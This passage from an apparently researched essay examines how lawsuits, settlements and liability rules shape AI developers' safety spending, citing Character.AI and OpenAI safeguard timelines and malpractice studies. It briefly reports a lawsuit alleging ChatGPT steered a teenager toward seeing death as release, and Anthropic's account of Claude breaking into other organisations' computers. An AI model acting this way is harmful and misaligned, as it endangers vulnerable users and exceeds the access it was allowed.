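High care is cheapest for the developer when verdicts depend closely on how much care it took, because high care then almost removes the chance of having to pay. If verdicts are nearly random, extra care barely changes that chance, so the developer chooses low care. Calfee and Craswell found that a company may take too much care or too little even if courts are unbiased, meaning they are as likely to set the standard too high as too low.

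Confidential settlements over injuries probably move AI developers closer to the nearly random case. A competitor can see that Character.AI and Google settled with families, but not whether a better age check would have reduced the payments. If a developer expects to pay after a child's death regardless of its precautions, it has little legal reason to take them. Other developers can learn more from the Anthropic copyright settlement, because they know they can avoid that kind of claim by not using pirated books.

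Legal uncertainty is expensive even for a company that hardly changes its behaviour. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that this is why large companies lobby for clear rules and sometimes accept less favourable ones to get them. That may be partly why OpenAI told the states suing it that it wanted industry-wide policies, though it also wanted to hold competitors to the same restrictions.

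A traditional remedy for claims that victims never bring is to increase the damages in successful cases. If only one victim in four recovers anything, the court awards four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell warn that this can cause excessive caution if a company can lower its chance of liability by being more careful. In the case where verdicts depend on the developer's level of care, ordinary damages already lead it to take more care than is worthwhile, so the right multiplier would be below one. Craswell (1999) later found in *Deterrence and Damages* that the best penalty can be higher or lower than the traditional formula gives, depending on how the law sets penalties.

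### When one company supplies the model and another uses it

Many AI products involve two companies, one that develops the model and another that builds a service on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one developer supplies its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. The firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers.

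In the main version of the economic model, the developer isn't liable for accidents. It still has a reason to make its AI safer, because the firms will pay more for AI that causes fewer accidents. But bargaining gives the developer only part of the benefit, so it may spend less on safety than the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit. The firms generally spend more than that amount, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors.

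An appendix to Tsoy's paper adds developer liability to the model. Liability makes accidents more expensive for the developer, so preventing them is worth more. But it also lowers profits and shrinks the business, and a smaller business gains less from each improvement in safety. The net effect depends on how much of the accident cost further training could remove. In Tsoy's equations, the incentive to invest grows with the product of the avoidable accident cost and the margin left after all other costs.

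Suppose the avoidable cost is $1 per sale and the margin is $60, so multiplying the two gives 60. A new liability that adds $0.50 in avoidable costs and $5 in unavoidable ones raises that figure to 82.5 ($1.50 × $55), and safety spending goes up. A liability that adds $0.20 in avoidable costs and $25 in unavoidable ones lowers it to 42 ($1.20 × $35), and safety spending goes down. A developer that has to pay for injuries it can't prevent may therefore spend less on preventing the ones it can.

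If a regulator only moves existing liability from the firms that use a model to its developer, safety spending and profits don't change, because the developer charges the firms more. Disputes over which of them to sue would then matter less for safety than they seem to. But this result assumes that every company can pay damages, and moving liability to the developer would matter if the firm using its model were judgment-proof. The developer also has to know what accidents cost before it can include that cost in its fees, and it may not know if the firms settle in secret.

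The economic model does not cover suits over ChatGPT in which OpenAI both developed the AI model and ran the service. It also leaves out catastrophes and covers only smaller errors whose frequency falls steadily with more safety training.

### Near misses and harm too large to pay for

Ordinary damages work poorly for catastrophes because no company could pay for one. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts use smaller cases to charge developers for the catastrophic risks those cases reveal. Suppose an AI model breaks into a hospital's computers and does $2 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same carelessness created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, most of which the developer would never pay.

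Under Weil's proposal, the court would award the hospital its $2 million and add punitive damages for the risk that the developer took with everyone else. If the carelessness was likely to cause only this one smaller case, the punitive damages would be $100 million, and the developer would have a reason to spend up to about $102 million to remove the danger, instead of $2 million. If it was likely to cause ten smaller cases, the punitive damages in each would be $10 million.

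The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of the disaster was really 1 in a million, the right addition is only $1 million. Jurors would have to choose between expert estimates that might differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and a guess that was much too high could keep a useful product off the market.

Current law is another obstacle. Weil wants punitive damages to be available even when nobody acted maliciously or recklessly, but most states require roughly that kind of conduct. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and the ratio in this example is 50 to 1. Legislators could change the state rules but not the constitutional limit.

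Settlements would weaken the proposal but not defeat it. A hospital that could win $102 million in court has a strong bargaining position, even though it lost only $2 million. If it settled for $20 million, the developer would pay $18 million for the catastrophic risk, which is far less than $100 million but much more than it would pay now. If the settlement were secret, other developers might never hear of the near miss or learn how to prevent one.

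A developer that expected a $100 million award after each disclosure would also have a much stronger reason not to search its records for near misses. Courts could reduce the award for incidents that a developer finds and reports promptly, but if an unreported incident had only a 10% chance of coming to light, reporting it would be cheaper only if the court cut the award by more than 90%.

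## What AI companies changed after claims, and what they left unchanged

In theory, claims can lead companies to spend more or less on safety. Character.AI and OpenAI, which have faced most of the families' lawsuits, have both changed their chatbots repeatedly since 2024. Their announcements show when they made each change, but it is much harder to establish why.

### Character.AI's changes

| Date | What Character.AI did | Stage of the litigation |
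|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a suicide hotline pop-up and limits on sexual dialogue with minors | Around the day Megan Garcia sued |
| December 2024 | Announced a separate model for teenagers | Days after a second suit |
| March 2025 | Offered parents a summary of their child's activity | Both suits pending |
| October 2025 | Announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s | Five months after the Garcia order, six weeks after three more suits |
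| 2026 | Announced more mental health resources, closer monitoring and a way to block other users | After the January settlement |

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* dates the first changes to the day of Garcia's suit. The blog post announcing them did not mention the case, but the company linked to it from a message of condolence to her family, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The work had probably begun earlier. Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, relays the company's statement that it had invested significantly in trust and safety over the previous six months. Garcia's son had died eight months before she sued, so if the company knew of his death, that investment may have been a response to it.

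Character.AI had also started work on its teen model before the second suit. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company had developed the model over the previous month, while the suit was only days old. The suit could have affected when the company announced the model, but not its decision to build it.

The biggest change was Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which took effect on 25 November 2025. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Some earlier protections had relied on the age users gave, which is easy to fake (TechYes, *Character ai under 18 chat ban*). The company now combined its own age checks with tools from the firm Persona, according to The Record.

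Under the ban, teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The Kentucky Attorney General's lawsuit alleges that the Stories feature lets minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between characters. The restrictions are also voluntary. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing in which 40 attorneys general warned that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them.

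Nobody outside the settlements with the five families can tell whether they require the company to keep the ban. The only public indication of the terms is a joint statement with the families' law firm, which AEI quotes. It credits Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on safety and promises that the company will push others to adopt similar standards. The praise is weak evidence that the steps worked, because the law firm had just settled with the company.

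### OpenAI's changes

| Date | What OpenAI did | Stage of the litigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Added reminders to take a break during long sessions | Before the Raines sued |
| 26 August 2025 | Announced plans for parental controls and emergency contacts | The day the Raines sued |
| September 2025 | Launched parental controls | One month after the suit |
| January 2026 | Began estimating users' ages | After seven more suits in November |
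| February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o and described new tests using long simulated conversations | As a court grouped the California cases |
| 7 May 2026 | Launched Trusted Contact for adults | Grouped cases pending |
| 18 August 2026 | Launched ChatGPT for Teens | Grouped cases and Florida's suit pending |
| 30 October 2026 | Announced limits on weapons answers for teens and violence safeguards for everyone | Two weeks after eight states sued |

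None of these changes followed a settlement or a ruling on fault, because OpenAI has had neither in the injury suits.

Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was developing tools to detect distress.

OpenAI went further on 26 August, hours after news of the Raine suit, according to The Peak. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. This is fairly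 direct evidence that the Raine case, or the news coverage of it, affected when OpenAI published its plans. It is much weaker evidence that the case affected the plans themselves, since OpenAI could hardly have drawn them all up in a few hours.

OpenAI first raised the idea of letting ChatGPT alert a person chosen by the user in August 2025, and launched the feature in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), trained staff review each case before anyone gets an alert, and aim to finish in under an hour. The alert includes no chat transcript. The feature protects only adults who sign up and whose contact accepts.

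ChatGPT for Teens combined many of the earlier tools. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that teenagers get a reminder to take a break after using ChatGPT for 90 minutes within three hours, and that they or their parents can set hours when it is unavailable. The protections also apply to users whom OpenAI's software classifies as under 18, whatever birthdate they gave. Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI still lets teenagers hold open-ended conversations.

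OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". A defendant has reason to write this whether or not it is true, because admitting that a lawsuit prompted a safeguard could suggest that the older product was inadequate.

### Lawsuits and the other pressures

Character.AI's ban came after nine weeks of pressure from governments and families. On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general published a letter to AI chatbot companies. The letter warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," according to 404 Media. The FTC opened its inquiry on 11 September. On 16 September, families filed three more suits and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. California passed its companion chatbot law in October, and on 28 October two senators announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI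 announced its ban the next day.

The FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. It used its power to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC can't fine a company through such a study, but it can use what it learns to decide whom to investigate. No findings were known by early December 2026.

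SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Character.AI's reasons for the ban, which were news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. The company did not mention the lawsuits, but like OpenAI, it had a legal reason not to.

OpenAI also faced pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were still reviewing its restructuring. On 5 September 2025 they wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT and the safety of young users. OpenAI launched parental controls later that month. Needing two officials' cooperation within weeks probably gives a company a stronger reason to act quickly than a trial that may be years away.

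Lawsuits can also cause changes indirectly. The Illinois Attorney General's office states that several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia's 2024 wrongful death suit. Even if a regulator's questions led to the ban, the suit may have prompted them. A complaint also gives reporters a detailed story to publish.

However, press coverage can lead a company to change its rules without a family's lawsuit. TechYes notes that Meta changed its rules for teenagers after Reuters reported that the company's internal policies had let chatbots talk to minors in sensual ways.

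Banning under-18s from its chats probably cost Character.AI less than it seems. The ban affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reports that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had said earlier safety changes had already lost the company much of its under-18 audience. He was also trying to turn the app from a chat service into a broader entertainment platform. If under-18s used a tenth of the $10 million a month that Character.AI was spending on computing, ending their chats would have saved up to $1 million a month.

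Character.ai's monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the ban. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that nearly half of it came from advertising, which the company introduced only in mid-2025, so the growth doesn't show that the ban cost the company no revenue. Rijo also reports that lawsuits and regulators scared away investors. The company badly needed money, so it had a commercial reason to look safer, and that reason came partly from the threat of liability.

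### What the order of events can show

A change that a company made before it was sued could still be a response to an earlier claim against another company. OpenAI added break reminders before the Raines sued it, but more than nine months after Garcia sued Character.AI. OpenAI's lawyers had surely read Garcia's complaint by then.

When a company makes a change after a lawsuit, the timing is only weak evidence that the lawsuit caused it. Since August 2025, new suits, letters and bills have been so frequent that almost any safety announcement would closely follow one of them. Timing can also hide a real effect, because a serious safeguard may take a year to build and appear long after the claim that prompted it.

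The Garcia order and the January settlement are even harder to connect to particular changes. Character.AI announced no comparable restriction in the weeks after the order, and much else had happened by the time of the ban. Its 2026 measures came after the settlement, but California's new law had taken effect a week before the settlement, and Kentucky sued the day after it.

A better test would measure the safety of many chatbots before and after their developers were sued, and compare them with similar chatbots whose developers weren't. No such study appears to exist. The present evidence supports only the conclusion that claims affected when companies announced some safeguards, and probably contributed to the decision to build them.

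### Whether the safeguards work

Companies announce safeguards much more often than outsiders test them. In late 2024, Futurism tested several suicide-themed characters on Character.AI and found that the new hotline pop-up rarely appeared, even when the tester urgently declared suicidal intent. Little had changed weeks later. The journalist's test had no stated error rate, but a large sample wasn't necessary to show that the pop-up often failed at its basic task.

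OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI chose the tests and defined what counted as a good answer.

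An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens was much less favourable. In October 2026, seven weeks after the launch, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after extensive testing found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can handle conversations about suicide much better than before and still be a poor product for a 13-year-old.

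One recent lawsuit suggests that filters that look for a user in crisis might miss some harmful conversations until very late. The father of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, turned its chats with Mathias to philosophy until he believed that living meant suffering and dying would free him. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems. OpenAI has not had a chance to test these claims in court, and it is unclear which safeguards were active during the conversations.

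### Companies that nobody sued

If claims create an informal rule for the industry, companies that were never sued should also change. According to eWeek, Anand hoped for this and told CNBC that the ban "raises the bar for everybody else".

Meta is the best example of a competitor following with a similar change. It suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, but it was under legal pressure itself, as it was about to face a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its social networks.

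Smaller companies may have done less. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 questions in 16 safety categories to 16 popular platforms and found a "critical safety deficit". The benchmark tested the platforms at only one time, so it can't show whether they had improved since Garcia sued, but it suggests that her case had not made the whole industry safe. A teenager who left Character.AI because of the ban could easily have moved to a less safe app.

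### How claims can reduce safety work

Litigation can discourage a company from studying its own product, because discovery may put the results in front of a jury. The clearest evidence comes from social media, where a judge in Washington, DC, ordered Meta in October 2025 to hand over internal communications. The judge found that Meta's lawyers had used them to advise researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce liability. Meta called the communications routine legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted any research findings.

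No similar case involving an AI developer's safety research is publicly known. Some developers have published findings that hurt them. OpenAI's explanation of how its safeguards weaken closely matches what the Raines allege, and their lawyers can quote it. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, though the company calls such conversations extremely rare. Anthropic published an account of how Claude broke into other organisations' computers.

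These disclosures show that developers still publish some information despite the fear of litigation. Outsiders can't tell from them how much that fear suppresses, because they never see the studies that lawyers persuaded developers not to run. Developers may also benefit from publishing, because candour can reassure regulators and users, and a warning can help their defence.

Claims can also use up money that would have paid for safety work. If each of 50 suits cost $1.5 million to defend, the total would be $75 million, or about 14 months of Character.AI's revenue at its peak. OpenAI could absorb that cost much more easily. Character Technologies partly blamed its failure on potential litigation liabilities, and Bot Mutiny relays that the company cut staff and replaced its own models with adapted open-weight ones to save money. Nothing public shows that it cut safety work to pay lawyers,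 though a company running out of money has less to spend on both.

The best-documented effect of claims is that a company withdraws a product instead of repairing it. Character.AI spent a year adding filters, a teen model and parental tools, and then removed open-ended chat for minors. Withdrawal can be the right decision when nobody knows how to make a product safe, and the company referred to concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teens "even when content controls work perfectly". But a ban gives the company little reason to keep working on a safer version for teenagers, and it also takes the chats away from those who found them helpful.

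### Lessons from medical malpractice

Medicine is the best-studied test of whether the threat of lawsuits makes people more careful. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. The studies compared places, periods or doctors with more and less liability risk, which they measured by factors such as insurance premiums and limits on damages.

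| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Found no link with liability risk | Found limited or partial evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of obstetric care, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

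Doctors react to the risk of being sued, but often in ways that don't help patients. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties. 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% said they had recently restricted their practice, for example by dropping risky procedures. The doctors were describing their own behaviour during a malpractice insurance crisis, so the survey may overstate the problem. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found firmer evidence in military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers can't sue over their treatment. Hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health.

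These results give reason not to assume that more claims will make chatbots safer, but the comparison with medicine has limits. Insurance pays most malpractice claims, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on personal record. AI developers may have to pay a much larger share themselves, particularly if insurers exclude AI. A developer can also change a product for every user at once, whereas a hospital has to change the habits of many people. Most of the studies compare higher liability with lower liability, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with none.

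Anaesthesia is a more encouraging example. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists began collecting insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, most of which had never produced a court ruling. Reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. Monitoring patients' oxygen became standard, and deaths and insurance premiums later fell, partly because of other improvements. Specialists could use the files to look for patterns across hundreds of injuries without naming patients or publishing what each one received. AI developers and their insurers could share settled claims in the same way, and confidentiality clauses that cover only names and amounts wouldn't prevent it.

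### Victims who can sue and disasters that haven't happened

The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI mostly address suicide, delusions, sexual conversations with children and violence, all of which had already led to lawsuits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* describes OpenAI's October 2026 plans. ChatGPT will tell teenagers less about weapons and security systems, and it will limit its reconstructions of past mass attacks. These plans also followed lawsuits, filed by families of people shot at a school in British Columbia and at Florida State University.

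No victims can bring a claim over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on a better system for detecting suicidal users, which would save $15 million by preventing five lawsuits a year costing $3 million each. The same $5 million could reduce the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 100,000. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, that precaution is worth $100 million to society. But if the company is worth $300 billion and can't lose more than that, the precaution is worth only $3 million to its owners. A developer that thought only about liability would therefore pay for the detection system but not for the disaster precaution.

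Developers spend money on managing catastrophic risks, probably for reasons other than past claims. Anthropic published its first policy for managing these risks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December, almost a year before the first suit over a chatbot user's death. Founders' beliefs, employees' concerns and the prospect of regulation are more likely explanations, although fear of future liability may have played a part.

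No major developer is publicly known to have tied its safety spending to liability. Anthropic comes closest in its share filing, where it warns that losses from a severe AI incident could exceed the available insurance. That warning informs investors of a financial risk but doesn't explain how the company sets its safety budget.

Lawsuits over ordinary harms could even draw staff away from catastrophic risks, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. Some safety work reduces both kinds of risk. OpenAI has described a system that sends conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, who can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. This system could catch someone planning to shoot a classmate or carry out a biological attack. It would do little about a model that breaks into computers during its own safety tests. For that risk, a law like California's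 SB 53 may give developers a more direct incentive than any private claim, because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its published safety plan even if no one has been hurt.
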